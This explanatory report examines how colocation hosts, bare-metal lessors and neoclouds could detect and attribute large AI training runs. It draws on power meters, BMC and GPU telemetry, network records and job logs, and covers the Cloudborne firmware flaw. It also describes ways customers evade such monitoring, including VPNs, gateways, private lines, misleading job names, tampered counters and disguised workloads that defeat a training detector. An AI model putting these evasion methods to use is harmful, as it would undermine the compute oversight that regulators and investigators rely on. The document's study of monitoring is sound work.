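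Billing meters are much slower than this. Utilities typically charge large customers according to their average demand over 15 or 30 minutes. A 15-minute average spans about 900 one-second cycles. In the invented hall, a 3-megawatt swing would change that average by a kilowatt or so, out of 10,000 kilowatts, and no later analysis could recover the cycles.

Rack power units, the strips that distribute electricity within a rack, let a host measure the power drawn by each rack or even each outlet. Hosts commonly collect these readings every minute or every few minutes, which is enough to prevent overloads and bill retail tenants. The tracker needs a reading every half second, 120 times as often as once a minute. Vercellino and colleagues write, however, that colocation operators often have limited visibility into how much power racks and servers use.

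Hosts also decide which readings to keep for commercial reasons. A host needs to keep billing totals for years for its accounts. Two readings a second from each of 100 racks would come to about 17 million readings a day, which is cheap to store, but a host has little use for them once it has dealt with any fault. An investigator who wants to see how power draw rises and falls during a training run will usually have to get a fast meter installed before the run ends, because only the averages are likely to remain afterwards.

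The averages still show when heavy use began, how high it went, when it stopped and whether it followed a daily pattern. Two months at a steady 10 megawatts would fit a training run better than a chatbot, but cryptocurrency mining, scientific computing and large batches of inference can be just as steady.

The utility may have better data than the host. Grid operators use phasor measurement units, sensors that typically report the state of the grid 30 or 60 times a second. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) found in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* that these sensors are highly effective for slow oscillations and less accurate for fast ones. The one-second rhythm of training counts as slow. Utilities can record the full electrical waveform to capture fast oscillations, but the US Department of Energy notes that streaming waveforms continuously strains their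 communication and storage.

| Measurement | Time between readings | Who normally has it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | 15 or 30 minutes | Utility and host | Size of the load, start and end of heavy use, daily pattern |
| Rack power unit | A minute or more, as hosts usually collect it | Host | The same for single racks |
| Grid sensor | 1/30 or 1/60 of a second | Utility or grid operator | Rhythm of everything behind a substation or grid connection |
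| Fast meter on a hall | Half a second or less | Nobody, unless someone installs it | Rhythm of a synchronised run in that hall |
| Probe on a GPU's cables | Five-millionths of a second or less | Researchers | Type of work on one GPU |

Grid sensors register only the power a data centre takes from the grid. In July 2024, a power line fault in Northern Virginia caused about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load to switch to backup power. Cheerla and Yogarathnam point out that such a switch can look the same in the utility's records as thousands of servers stopping work. Meters between the backup supply and the servers would show the difference, but those meters belong to the host or its tenant.

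### Batteries, smoothing and shared buildings

Large power swings can disturb the grid's frequency, and swings that repeat at certain rates can set off larger oscillations between distant generators. Data centres therefore have good reasons other than secrecy to flatten their load. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) lists several methods under development: limits on how fast the GPUs' power may change, batteries at the substation, and capacitors in the racks or next to the GPUs. The batteries and capacitors charge when power draw is low in each cycle and discharge when it is high.

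Whether smoothing hides the rhythm of training depends on where it happens. A battery at the substation flattens the utility's readings, but a fast meter inside the building would still record the full swing. So would a meter on the battery, which charges and discharges at the pace of the training. If the smoothing happens inside the rack, only measurements close to the chips would still show the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested partial filtering between the chips and the meter, but not storage large enough to flatten the load completely, so the 96% figure does not apply to a building with such storage.

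Grid rules are likely to make smoothing more common. Southern Company, a utility group in the south-eastern United States, limits each large facility's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, which covers the usual rhythm of training. The invented hall, with its swing of 3 megawatts, could comply without smoothing, but a campus of several hundred megawatts running a single job could not. But the same rule may also produce better evidence, because 15-minute averages are too coarse to check compliance. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, already plans to require higher-resolution recorders.

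If one meter records the combined load of several tenants, the host also cannot tell whose servers produced a training rhythm in the total. It may still be able to detect that a run is under way, even when the loads are heavily mixed. In the simulations, the tracker found a main run that used only a fifth of the computing power. To locate the run, the host would need fast readings from separate halls or racks.

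One tenant can also mix kinds of work. In *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026) modelled a data centre in which inference and queued batch jobs, such as training, share the same GPUs. They used records of 98,000 jobs from a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 44 million requests to language models on Microsoft's cloud. Inference had priority, and batch jobs used the spare capacity when users were less active. At intermediate mixes, total power was often steadier than with either kind of work alone. The power use of such a data centre could therefore look flat, like that of a long training run, even if no such run took place.

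Several runs may also look like a single large one. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) describes campuses that increasingly fill up with near-identical jobs. A billing meter could not distinguish ten separate 1-megawatt runs from one 10-megawatt run, because both use the same amount of electricity. The difference matters to a regulator that sets its threshold by the size of a single run.

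### From megawatts to chips

Electricity use puts a fairly firm limit on the number of GPUs in a hall if the investigator knows what the meter covers and which hardware the tenant has. A meter at the site's grid connection includes cooling and electrical losses. Mughees and colleagues put this overhead at 9.1–16.7% of a facility's energy, assuming the site uses 1.1 to 1.2 times as much energy as its computing equipment. For the invented hall's 10-megawatt computing load, the site meter would read 11 to 12 megawatts.

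The type of hardware matters more. Mughees and colleagues put the power draw of an Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs, at 190 to 230 kilowatts. At 190 kilowatts per rack, 10 megawatts can supply 52 full racks, or 3,744 GPUs. If a 72-GPU rack of somewhat older equipment draws roughly 140 kilowatts, the same power can supply 71 racks, or 5,112 GPUs. H100 servers need less power per chip. In a test cited by Vercellino and colleagues, a server with eight H100s peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during training.

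| Equipment | Power per unit | Units in 10 MW | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, upper figure | 230 kW | 43 | 3,096 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, lower figure | 190 kW | 52 | 3,744 |
| 72-GPU rack, assumed figure | 140 kW | 71 | 5,112 |
| Server with eight H100s, measured peak | 8.4 kW | 1,190 | 9,520 |

The GPU count therefore varies by a factor of three with the generation of hardware. The host can narrow the range with its delivery forms and rack plan. It should also use measured power where it can, because manufacturers' ratings are often higher than what the equipment draws. The eight-GPU server was rated at 10.2 kilowatts, and using that figure would give only about 7,800 GPUs.

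All these counts assume that GPU servers use the whole 10 megawatts. But a cluster also needs power for storage and network equipment, and tenants lease some capacity that they don't use. This is probably why Core Scientific's figures for its own sites imply only about 3,500 GPUs per 10 megawatts, even though most of those GPUs must predate Vera Rubin.

To estimate the total operations in a training run, one starts with the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran. An energy reading alone is a poor substitute because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared computation an energy total could fail to rule out. From measurements on A100s, they put the worst case at 1.16 times the most work the machine could have done in the declared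 format over the whole period. The figure fell to 0.059 under the most favourable conditions they considered, in which the inspector can, among other things, re-run the declared work. A host that has only the monthly total is much closer to the worst case.

### Why the readings name nobody

In the invented example, the host's ordinary records would show the hall's load climbing to 10 megawatts, staying there for 60 days and then falling. Together with the rack plan, they would indicate a cluster of several thousand GPUs in continuous heavy use, most likely for training. If a fast meter, with no smoothing between it and the GPUs, showed a single strong rhythm across the whole hall, the case for training would be considerably stronger, and ten unrelated small runs would be unlikely.

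Power readings do not identify a customer. Each reading comes with a meter number and a time, and the host has to look up the name in its contracts, where it would find the lessor. The readings do not distinguish the neocloud, the shell company, the laboratory or the sponsor from anyone else. Two laboratories that trained similar models on the same cluster, one after the other, could leave nearly identical traces, and the host might notice only a short gap between them. An investigator with the neocloud's rental records could still use the dates of that gap to find out which customers had the machines around that time.

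## What can a bare-metal lessor still see after handing over the servers?

Once a bare-metal lessor has handed over its servers, it can no longer list the running programs, open files or read job logs. But it still controls some equipment outside the operating system, usually the baseboard management controller (BMC) in each server, often the switches that connect the servers, and in newer clusters a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own computer. It can use this equipment to learn which machines a customer had, how hard the GPUs worked and which outside addresses the machines exchanged data with. Engineers call this out-of-band monitoring, because the readings travel over a management network separate from the customer's.

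Nvidia's Infra Controller (NICo) is open-source software for renting out whole servers, which Nvidia offers to its cloud partners and other operators. NICo's manuals describe what happens to a server from delivery to wiping. Lessors that use other software have to do most of the same jobs, so they should have similar records.

### From delivery to handover

A lessor's records of a server begin before it has a customer. According to Nvidia's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle*, NICo contacts the BMC of each newly installed server and collects an inventory of its processors, GPUs, network cards and drives. It uses serial numbers to match each DPU to its server, compares the contents with the expected model, tests the hardware and records the version of the firmware, the built-in software that runs each component. The lessor therefore has an exact count of its GPUs, while a colocation host has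 to estimate the number from deliveries and power use. An investigator could compare the lessor's serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. According to Nvidia, a recent version of NICo also raises an alert if a GPU is missing from the expected inventory, so a lessor should notice if somebody removes one.

The lessor also has the customer's order, which gives a name, the number and type of machines, and the rental dates. Heim and colleagues suggest that the hardware requested is the simplest clue to what a customer plans to do, since few customers other than AI developers need tens of thousands of AI chips on a very fast network. The number of chips and the rental dates also set an upper limit on the size of any training run. Customers can often falsify their names and addresses, but Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible to alter the technical billing data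 on chips and dates.

The upper limit is loose when the customer is a neocloud with a multi-year contract. The neocloud could have used the chips for one very large training run, for hundreds of small ones or to run a chatbot, and it probably had many customers of its own.

The lessor next allocates particular machines, and NICo stores an identifier for the customer's organisation with each rental (the "tenant_organization_id" in Nvidia's *Overview*). The lessor can therefore look up which customer had a given server on a given day. The FBI needed this kind of record in Reston, where only DigitalOne could match an internet address to a machine. The identifier shows which organisation rented the server from the lessor, even if someone else used it.

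The server then boots over the network and installs the operating system the customer chose. The lessor can record which operating system it delivered and when, but it can infer little about the planned work from a standard version of Linux, and the customer can replace it later. NICo also locks the firmware settings and blocks the connection between the operating system and the BMC. The customer takes over once the server begins to boot, and Nvidia's *Scope and Boundaries* places everything above that point outside NICo's responsibilities.

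### What the BMC reports

On the DGX B300, an Nvidia server with eight GPUs, the BMC supplies an inventory, temperature and power readings, and an event log, according to Nvidia's *Redfish APIs Support*. Redfish is the standard interface that other computers use to read from a BMC and send it commands. The lessor can use it to restart the server or limit its power use. Cisco describes similar functions for one of its GPU servers, including a remote console that displays what a monitor plugged into the server would show.

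Event logs typically record restarts, overheating and failed parts, with the time of each. They help to establish when a server was in service, but not what it was doing. The text console may reveal slightly more, because NICo logs each server's console output, which on Linux usually includes start-up messages, hardware errors and a login prompt with the machine's name. If the customer named its machines after a project or a client, that name could appear in the lessor's logs.

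The GPU readings are the best evidence of what kind of work the customer did. Nvidia's manual for its cluster-management software (Nvidia, 2025) lists the readings that may be available through Redfish on the GB200, a system with up to 72 GPUs in a rack. Collecting them requires no monitoring software in the customer's operating system. The table gives the main readings and what a lessor might learn from each.

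| Reading for each GPU | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Power, energy, temperature and voltage | Whether the GPU was idle or busy, and for how long |
| Activity of the tensor cores, circuits that multiply matrices | Whether the work was likely to be AI, which depends heavily on matrix multiplication |
| Activity in 16-, 32- and 64-bit number formats | AI or scientific simulation, which more often needs 64-bit precision |
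| Share of memory capacity and memory speed in use | Whether a large model or dataset filled the GPU; whether memory speed limited the work |
| Traffic over NVLink (between GPUs) and PCIe (to the rest of the server) | Whether the GPU worked alone or constantly exchanged data with others |
| Errors, resets and slowdowns from heat or power limits | Faults and interruptions |

The steady power use that a colocation host can see could equally come from AI, cryptocurrency mining or scientific simulation. With these readings, a lessor can largely rule out mining and simulation if it finds busy tensor cores, little 64-bit arithmetic and heavy traffic between GPUs. It would have more trouble telling training from large batches of inference.

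Nvidia says its list indicates which readings may be available, because they vary with the hardware and its firmware. Some may depend on the GPU driver, but a customer needs that driver to train a model on the GPUs anyway. Power readings are available on a wider range of machines. Nvidia's *Redfish API* describes software that collects power and performance data through the BMC on systems from the H100 to the GB300. In one of Nvidia's examples for the DGX B300, a GPU with a 700-watt limit draws 64 watts, so it is almost certainly idle.

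What the lessor can learn also depends on how often it takes readings. Rahman and Tajdari's detector relied on one reading a second. A lessor might achieve something similar through the BMC if the BMC refreshed its readings that often. Even one reading a minute would show how busy the GPUs were over days and weeks.

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in 2023 and 2024 and concluded that providers often already collect data on communication between servers and on how busy the chips are, because it helps them improve their services. The interviews covered cloud providers in general, so they may overstate what a bare-metal lessor saves. A lessor concerned only about breakdowns might save just temperatures and faults.

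It is also unclear how far an investigator could trust counters that a customer had tampered with. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three ways to measure computation on the chip and considers existing performance counters the weakest against an adversary, because chip designers intended them for debugging. Ansari also notes that each provider has data only on its own machines. A lessor that supplied half the GPUs for a run could easily mistake it for a run of half the size.

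### When something breaks

GPUs in large clusters fail often, and customers have to ask the lessor to replace them. A fault report links a named person to a server's serial number and a date. The customer may attach logs from its own operating system, which the lessor could not have collected through the BMC and which can contain user names or the names of running programs. When the customer is a neocloud, the person named in the report will normally be one of its engineers, but the logs may come from the end user's job.

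Replacing a part also changes the inventory, since the new part has a different serial number. NICo lets operators label machines under repair and pass fault reports to other service software. It schedules firmware updates for the main system and the BMC only on machines without a customer, so the update history offers a rough check on rental dates. An update in the middle of a supposed rental would be a reason to check whether the server was really in use.

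### What the network records contain

A port counter is the simplest network record. It counts the bytes and packets that enter and leave one socket on a switch or network card, along with errors. Counters take few resources to keep. They show when a machine was communicating and how much, but they contain no addresses.

A flow record describes one exchange between two machines. It lists the address at each end, the type of connection, the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes. Like an itemised phone bill, it leaves out the content. Routers, switches and some DPUs can produce flow records. To save space, many operators build them from a sample, such as one packet in every thousand. A sample will almost certainly pick up a large file transfer but may miss a short login.

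The DPU is well placed for this because it sits between the server and the outside network. In the set-up Nvidia recommends for bare-metal rentals, the lessor manages the DPU over the separate management network, and the DPU treats the customer's server as untrusted. A customer with full control of the operating system therefore cannot turn off the DPU's rules or counters. The DPU also has its own BMC, and Nvidia's *BMC Sensor Data* lists sensors for the DPU's temperature and for whether each network link is up.

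AI clusters usually have one network for outside connections and another, much faster one for traffic between GPUs. If each of the roughly 3,500 GPUs in the invented hall sent an average of 100 gigabits a second to GPUs in other servers, the total over 60 days would be about 227 million terabytes, none of which would leave the hall. A finished model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is only 2 terabytes, and a 100-gigabit line could carry it away in under three minutes. Delivering the model to the sponsor could therefore appear as one short spike in two months of records.

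The internal network is the better place to look for evidence of training. NICo keeps customers apart by assigning machines to partitions, and each machine can exchange data only with others in its partition. The partition settings show how many GPUs could have worked on one job. If the lessor also runs the internal switches, their counters would show thousands of machines sending data in sync. But a neocloud that rents the whole cluster may have a single partition and divide the machines among its own customers without telling the lessor.

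DPUs have mostly controlled the outside network, but for its Vera Rubin generation, Nvidia has extended the provider's DPU to the network cards that connect GPUs to one another. This gives the provider control over the cards' settings, which is different from reading the data that passes through them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes devices that would intercept the data exchanged between chips and check it against the customer's declared work. These devices would reveal much more than counters or flow records, but they still need substantial research and are not part of an ordinary rental.

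### Who is at the other end?

Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to exchange little data with the outside world while it is under way. That traffic is still the lessor's best technical clue to who the end user is, because every login and file transfer involves an outside address.

Public registries show which organisation holds each block of internet addresses. If repeated logins came from a block held by an AI laboratory, they would connect the laboratory to the servers even if the contract didn't name it. More often the address belongs to a home broadband company or a cloud provider, and an investigator would have to ask that company which customer was using it at the time. Similarly, a flow record of a large transfer can show which cloud company stores a dataset but not which account owns it.

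Customers have common ways to keep their addresses out of these records. A virtual private network (VPN) replaces the engineer's address with that of the VPN's server. Many companies also route staff connections through a gateway, a single computer that forwards them, so all staff appear to connect from the same address.

A private line gives the lessor even fewer clues about where traffic goes. It connects the cluster directly to another site without using the public internet, and the machines at both ends can use private addresses, which many organisations reuse. The lessor might see a large transfer to an address such as 10.0.0.5, which no public registry assigns to a particular company. An investigator would need the colocation host's cross-connect order and the carrier's records to find the other end.

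In the invented example, what the lessor can see depends on where the neocloud put its gateway. If engineers log in through a gateway inside the rented cluster, the lessor's flow records could contain the laboratory's address. If the gateway is in another building, the lessor would see only the neocloud's address. The sponsor's address would not appear in either case unless the sponsor itself connected to the cluster, for example to collect the weights.

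If an investigator finds an address from the cluster in a website's logs, the lessor can also work out which server and customer had it at the time. The recorded time has to be accurate, because NICo returns a customer's addresses to a shared pool when the rental ends, and somebody else may be using them a few hours later.

### Return, wiping and Cloudborne

When a customer gives up a server, NICo erases its drives, checks that the system will overwrite the memory, resets the network hardware and examines the firmware again. It also removes the customer's network settings, and it reports the release as complete only after the DPU has left all of the customer's networks. The lessor therefore knows exactly when the rental ended but no longer has the code, data or weights that were on the machine. An investigator has to rely on records the lessor stored elsewhere.

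Early bare-metal services did not wipe servers so thoroughly. In 2018 the firmware security company Eclypsium tested whether a change to a server's BMC would survive from one customer to the next. It rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud, at a data centre with few machines of that type, and noted the serial numbers. Its researchers changed one bit in a comment in the BMC's firmware, a harmless change that they could recognise later, and added a BMC user. They returned the server and rented more machines from a different account until they got the same one back.

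The serial number matched. IBM had removed the extra user, but the altered firmware, the BMC's logs and its main password were still there. Eclypsium called the weakness Cloudborne and warned that an attacker could use it to steal later customers' data or permanently disable the server. It also thought a new customer could learn about the previous one from the old logs.

Eclypsium first wrote to IBM in September 2018 and had seen no sign of a fix by mid-February 2019. IBM published its response later that month. Symmetrical Data Security's blog post *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019) reproduces the statement, in which IBM said it had begun reinstalling every BMC's firmware, erasing its logs and generating new passwords between customers. SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component* reported that IBM rated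 the flaw low severity. Eclypsium disagreed and scored it 9.3 out of 10.

IBM's fix protects the next customer, but it also erases BMC logs that could have helped to show when the previous customer's server was running and when it failed. A lessor that wants to keep this information has to copy it to another system before the wipe. NICo collects readings throughout the rental and can send them to separate monitoring software, so a lessor that uses it may still have them afterwards.

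A customer could in principle also have used Cloudborne to replace the BMC's firmware and make it report false temperatures or power use. On the servers that Eclypsium studied, software in the customer's operating system could send commands to the BMC without a password. NICo blocks this route during the rental. It can also require a server to prove cryptographically that its firmware is unchanged, but this check is off by default.

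### Leases that give the customer the BMC

IBM's customers had access to the BMC as part of the service, which is how Eclypsium could run its test. NICo gives customers no access to the BMC, but they can reach the server's text console through a service that checks who is renting the machine.

Some leases fall between the two and give both parties accounts on the BMC. The lessor's access then depends largely on what the customer's account allows. On the DGX B300, an administrator can change other users' passwords and restore the BMC to its factory settings. A customer with those powers could lock the lessor out or interrupt its monitoring, although the lessor would notice that the readings had stopped.

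If the customer has sole control of the BMC, the lessor loses the GPU readings, the event log and any up-to-date inventory. It still has the order, the serial numbers from before the handover, its fault reports and the records of any switches it runs. The rack's power readings are still available, but they belong to the colocation host.

A neocloud that rents an entire cluster has good reason to ask for the BMCs, which it needs to restart, check and wipe machines between its own customers. In the invented example, a lessor that kept the BMCs could show that thousands of GPUs did AI work for 60 days while the neocloud was renting them. If the lessor had handed over the BMCs, the neocloud would have those readings instead, along with the shell company's account records. An investigator who wants GPU telemetry should therefore find out who controls the BMCs before choosing which company to ask.

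## What does a neocloud see when it runs the cluster?

A neocloud that runs the cluster can tell one job from another, because customers start their jobs through software that the neocloud operates or monitors. Its records list each job, the account that submitted it and the machines it used, and often the IP address an engineer logged in from. A bare-metal lessor may be able to show that thousands of GPUs did AI work for two months, but it can't divide that time into separate jobs. Readers can check how much of this information a neocloud collects, and how much its staff may open, in the current documentation of the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe.

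### How a cluster assigns jobs to machines

Most managed clusters use Kubernetes, Slurm or both. Kubernetes runs software in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs. The customer sends Kubernetes a request that lists the container image to run, the number of GPUs and the storage volumes to attach. Kubernetes picks suitable machines, downloads the image and starts the containers.

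Slurm comes from supercomputing. A user submits a script and requests a number of machines, and Slurm queues the job until that many are free at once. This suits training, where all the GPUs have to work together. CoreWeave sells SUNK (Slurm on Kubernetes), which combines the two programs and uses a component called the Syncer to keep their records of each machine in agreement.

CoreWeave runs the Kubernetes control plane, including the server that receives every request and the database that stores the cluster's state. It also maintains the operating system images, the GPU drivers, the network between GPUs and the storage systems. Customers run their own programs and manage the contents of their storage. CoreWeave's database therefore contains the names of customers' container images and storage volumes, even though the programs and files themselves belong to the customers.

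### What the job records contain

For each job, CoreWeave's Syncer exports the Slurm account, the job's number, name and state, the machines it uses and the user who submitted it. The user appears as a number, and matching it to a name requires the customer's user directory. CoreWeave may have a copy of that directory, since its November 2025 release notes announce two features that create Slurm identities automatically and copy user accounts from the customer's own login system.

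CoreWeave's dashboard guide, *Slurm Job Metrics*, describes how the company combines these details with hardware readings. The dashboard shows when a job was waiting, running or finished, and how many GPUs it had. It also charts the GPUs' temperature, power, memory use and tensor-core activity. A lessor can get many of the same readings through the BMC, but only the neocloud can match them to a particular job.

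Errors appear on the same timeline. In CoreWeave's example, a job on H100s fell from 500 petaflops (5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second) to zero at about 15:15, when Slurm removed one server with a memory fault. CoreWeave assumes a maximum of 1,979 teraflops per H100, so the job must have had at least 253 GPUs. The fault in one server stopped the whole job, as happens in synchronised training. An inference service would normally have carried on with one server fewer.

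Storage activity is another good sign of training. According to CoreWeave, the charts typically show a large spike when a job loads its model and data, then smaller bursts of writing at regular intervals as it saves checkpoints. An inference service also loads a model but doesn't need to save it repeatedly. The size of each burst roughly indicates the model's size. A full checkpoint often takes about 14 bytes per weight, because it includes the optimizer state as well as the weights, so regular writes of 14 terabytes would suggest a model with about a trillion weights. The charts cover the network file system and local disks, so they wouldn't show checkpoints written directly to other kinds of storage.

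Customers can also turn on a tool that looks for GPUs lagging behind the rest of a job. It measures once a minute how fast the GPUs exchange data and sorts the readings by group size, with separate charts for groups of 32 or more and 512 or more. A group of over 512 GPUs that exchanges results continuously for weeks is very probably training one model.

The dashboard estimates each job's computing rate by multiplying the share of time the tensor cores are busy by an assumed maximum for the type of GPU, which is 5,000 teraflops for the GB200 and GB300. If the invented 10-megawatt hall had 3,500 of these GPUs, with tensor cores busy 40% of the time, the estimate would be 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ over the 60-day run. CoreWeave warns that the figure is idealised and a poor guide to the useful work done. It is still valuable as an upper limit, because a job that uses 8-bit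 or larger number formats can't have done more operations than this.

### Program output, logins and support messages

According to CoreWeave's *Data sources*, the company also logs the output and error messages of customers' containers. A training program usually prints its progress and may also print its settings, folder names or the model's name. But Slurm normally writes a job's output to a file on the customer's own storage, so a Slurm job may leave much less in these logs than a job started directly through Kubernetes.

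Audit logs record requests to the control plane and who made them. Google Cloud's *Kubernetes audit logs* lists the standard fields, which include the user's name and groups, the request itself and the internet addresses it came from, including those of any proxies. The log may therefore show an engineer's own address even when the request passes through a company gateway, although a user can falsify the earlier addresses in the list. CoreWeave's *Query logs and metrics* provides a query that customers can use to extract the addresses and groups for one cluster. An engineer who logs in to a machine and submits a job to Slurm may not appear in the Kubernetes log, because the request goes to Slurm instead.

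Nebius automatically collects audit logs once a customer opens an account, and only the customer's administrators can view them in its console. Customers can search the logs by fields including user name and ID, part of the access token, resource name and type, and region. By default, Nebius displays only control-plane events, such as the creation or deletion of a cluster. Customers have to ask for data-plane events, which show who read or wrote stored files. Nebius' *Quotas in Audit Logs* limits the number of these events per second, so the log of a training run that reads many files may be incomplete. CoreWeave lets customers choose whether to log access to stored files.

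A neocloud also collects personal information through its website and support desk. CoreWeave's *Privacy Policy*, updated in February 2026, lists account holders' names, companies, email addresses and telephone numbers, along with visitors' internet addresses, browser language and access times. It also covers support messages, attachments and conversations with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Support conversations may identify the end user more readily than any log, because the people who can explain why a run keeps failing usually work for the organisation training the model and may write from their work accounts.

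Retention periods for these records vary widely. The table gives the periods in CoreWeave's *Service levels and limits*, except for support sessions, which a separate policy covers.

| Record at CoreWeave | Collection | Kept for | Possible clue to the end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job records and GPU readings | Default | 3 months | Account, job name, numeric user ID |
| Output of programs; platform logs | Default | 7 days | Names in messages and file paths |
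| Kubernetes audit logs | Default | 3 months | User names and login addresses |
| Data exchange between GPUs | Optional | 3 months | None |
| Commands typed by support staff | Default | 12 months | Names that appear in the commands |

CoreWeave describes its retention periods for logs and metrics as best-effort guidelines, and according to another of its pages, some logs expire after two weeks. At the end of a 60-day run, the job records and audit logs would cover the whole run, and would continue to do so for about another month. The stored program output would cover only the last week. The customer may have a longer record, because CoreWeave offers a service that copies the audit logs to storage the customer chooses.

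### What staff may open

A neocloud can store records that few of its employees are allowed to read. CoreWeave's *Support Access Management* says its employees have no standing access to customers' environments. An employee who needs access has to request it, and it expires after eight hours. Since March 2026, customers have been able to opt in to approving each request themselves, in which case a request lapses if nobody answers it within two hours.

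CoreWeave says its staff typically use an account with administrator rights when they log in to a physical server. An administrator can usually read whatever is on a machine's disks, including code and data. The company records the commands its employees run and keeps the logs for 12 months, so an investigator could check whether anyone had looked at those files.

Crusoe has a stricter default. Its *Support Access* says support access is off until the customer enables it. The customer can choose a read-only role, which covers logs and metrics, or an operator role, which also lets engineers run diagnostic commands. Crusoe shows the customer each engineer's ID and stated reason for access. It says neither role gives access to secrets or to data inside the customer's containers.

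But Crusoe's *Removing All Access* warns that support engineers may run helper programs that open a command line on the server itself, and that these can provide access independently of the two roles. Somebody with a command line on a server can often reach the files of the containers running there. The engineers' access to customers' data therefore depends partly on which tools they use and whether they remove them afterwards.

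These rules govern entry to a customer's cluster and servers, but they don't obviously restrict the job records that a neocloud already has in its own monitoring system. CoreWeave's *SUNK Global* describes a dashboard that spans regions, organisations and clusters, and CoreWeave says it shows the ten largest running jobs by number of servers. A customer presumably sees only its own jobs, but a CoreWeave employee with permission to view every organisation could use the dashboard to find the jobs most likely to be large training runs in a few seconds.

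### How the early account compares with current practice

In 2024, Heim and colleagues sorted the data available to computing providers into five categories, drawing on interviews and on six companies' privacy policies, including CoreWeave's. Their account is still broadly right, but the two most technical categories have changed.

| Category | Examples | Heim and colleagues (2024) | Practice in 2026 |
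|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Names, billing addresses, login addresses | Collected, though customers can falsify much of it | Collected; CoreWeave can also copy accounts from a customer's login system |
| Billing-related technical information | Hardware requested, hours used | Collected | Collected; CoreWeave can export usage by the hour |
| Cluster-level technical information | Power use, traffic between servers | Collected for maintenance | Collected; details of GPU communication are optional at CoreWeave |
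| Node-level technical information | Activity of the GPUs and their memory | Collected by some providers | A standard part of CoreWeave's dashboards, for each job |
| Workload-level technical information | Code, data, training settings | Not collected | Still the customer's, but some of it can reach logs and optional tools |

Node-level readings are now an ordinary product feature. Customers pay for GPUs by the hour and want to know why a job is slow, so neoclouds have a commercial reason to collect and display these readings.

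The fifth category is less separate than it was. CoreWeave doesn't claim a right to inspect code or training data, and it says it limits employees' access to customer data to critical operations. But it stores program output for a week, which can include training settings. CoreWeave also now owns Weights & Biases, a tool that many developers use to record the settings and results of their training runs. A customer that uses the hosted version gives a company in the CoreWeave group a much better description of its model than any GPU reading could. Customers don't have to use it, and a customer that wanted to stay hidden would probably avoid it.

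### Can software readings alone reveal training?

Job records are less useful if a customer gives its jobs misleading names or runs its own scheduler inside rented machines. The neocloud would then have to infer the type of work from the GPUs' behaviour. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that distinguished ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They doubted that such results would hold in commercial clusters, where software and hardware vary more. They also warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if an operator had to report customers to a regulator.

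In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested how much an operator could learn about a workload from nine readings that Nvidia's standard management software provides. The readings are the activity of the GPU and of its memory, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and memory, and the data sent and received over the connection to the rest of the server. None of them contains code, data or weights. Collecting them once a second did not measurably slow the workload.

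Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation data-centre GPU. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Of the training runs, 421 included attempts to disguise the workload.

They cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here 400), then classified each window as training or not. On runs it had not been trained on, it was right for 98.2% of windows. It recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training. It was nearly as accurate with five-second windows.

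The disguised runs were the harder test. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises, measured how often they worked and retrained the detector on them. The early detector missed some disguises almost completely, but after retraining it caught every disguise it had been trained on. To estimate how well it would detect a new disguise, they removed each family of disguises from the training data in turn. Detection averaged 95.2%, excluding the final round. In that round the evader could study how the detector worked, and the detector caught 43 to 87% of the disguised work, depending on the method.

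Training is hard to hide because calculating how to change the weights takes extra computation. Processing the same amount of text takes roughly three times as much energy in training as in inference. A developer can spread out or reduce this extra work, but can't train the model without it.

The detector worked best on runs that used several GPUs, catching at least 99.6% of disguised ones even when it had not been trained on examples of that disguise. But every run in the experiment used a single server with at most eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be distinctive too, because they involve heavy communication. This is plausible but untested. Their figures also assume that nobody has tampered with the readings.

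A neocloud might need to collect data more often to use this method. CoreWeave's job dashboard refreshes once a minute by default, and its optional GPU communication readings also come once a minute. At that rate, most 30-second windows would contain one reading or none. Faster collection would take few resources, but an investigator can't assume that a neocloud was doing so before anyone asked.

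### What a 3% error rate does to 1,000 honest customers

Suppose a neocloud has 1,000 honest customers who use their GPUs for work other than training, and ten who are secretly training models. If it checks one 30-second window from each customer, a detector with a 3.06% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 31 of the honest ones. It would probably also catch all ten who are training, but about three-quarters of the 41 flagged customers would be innocent.

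Continuous monitoring produces many more alarms. A day contains 2,880 separate 30-second windows, so a GPU that never trains anything would average about 88 false alarms a day. If the errors occurred at random, nearly every honest customer would have some, but none would have them for most of the day. The neocloud could then ignore anyone with fewer than, say, 1,000 alarms a day.

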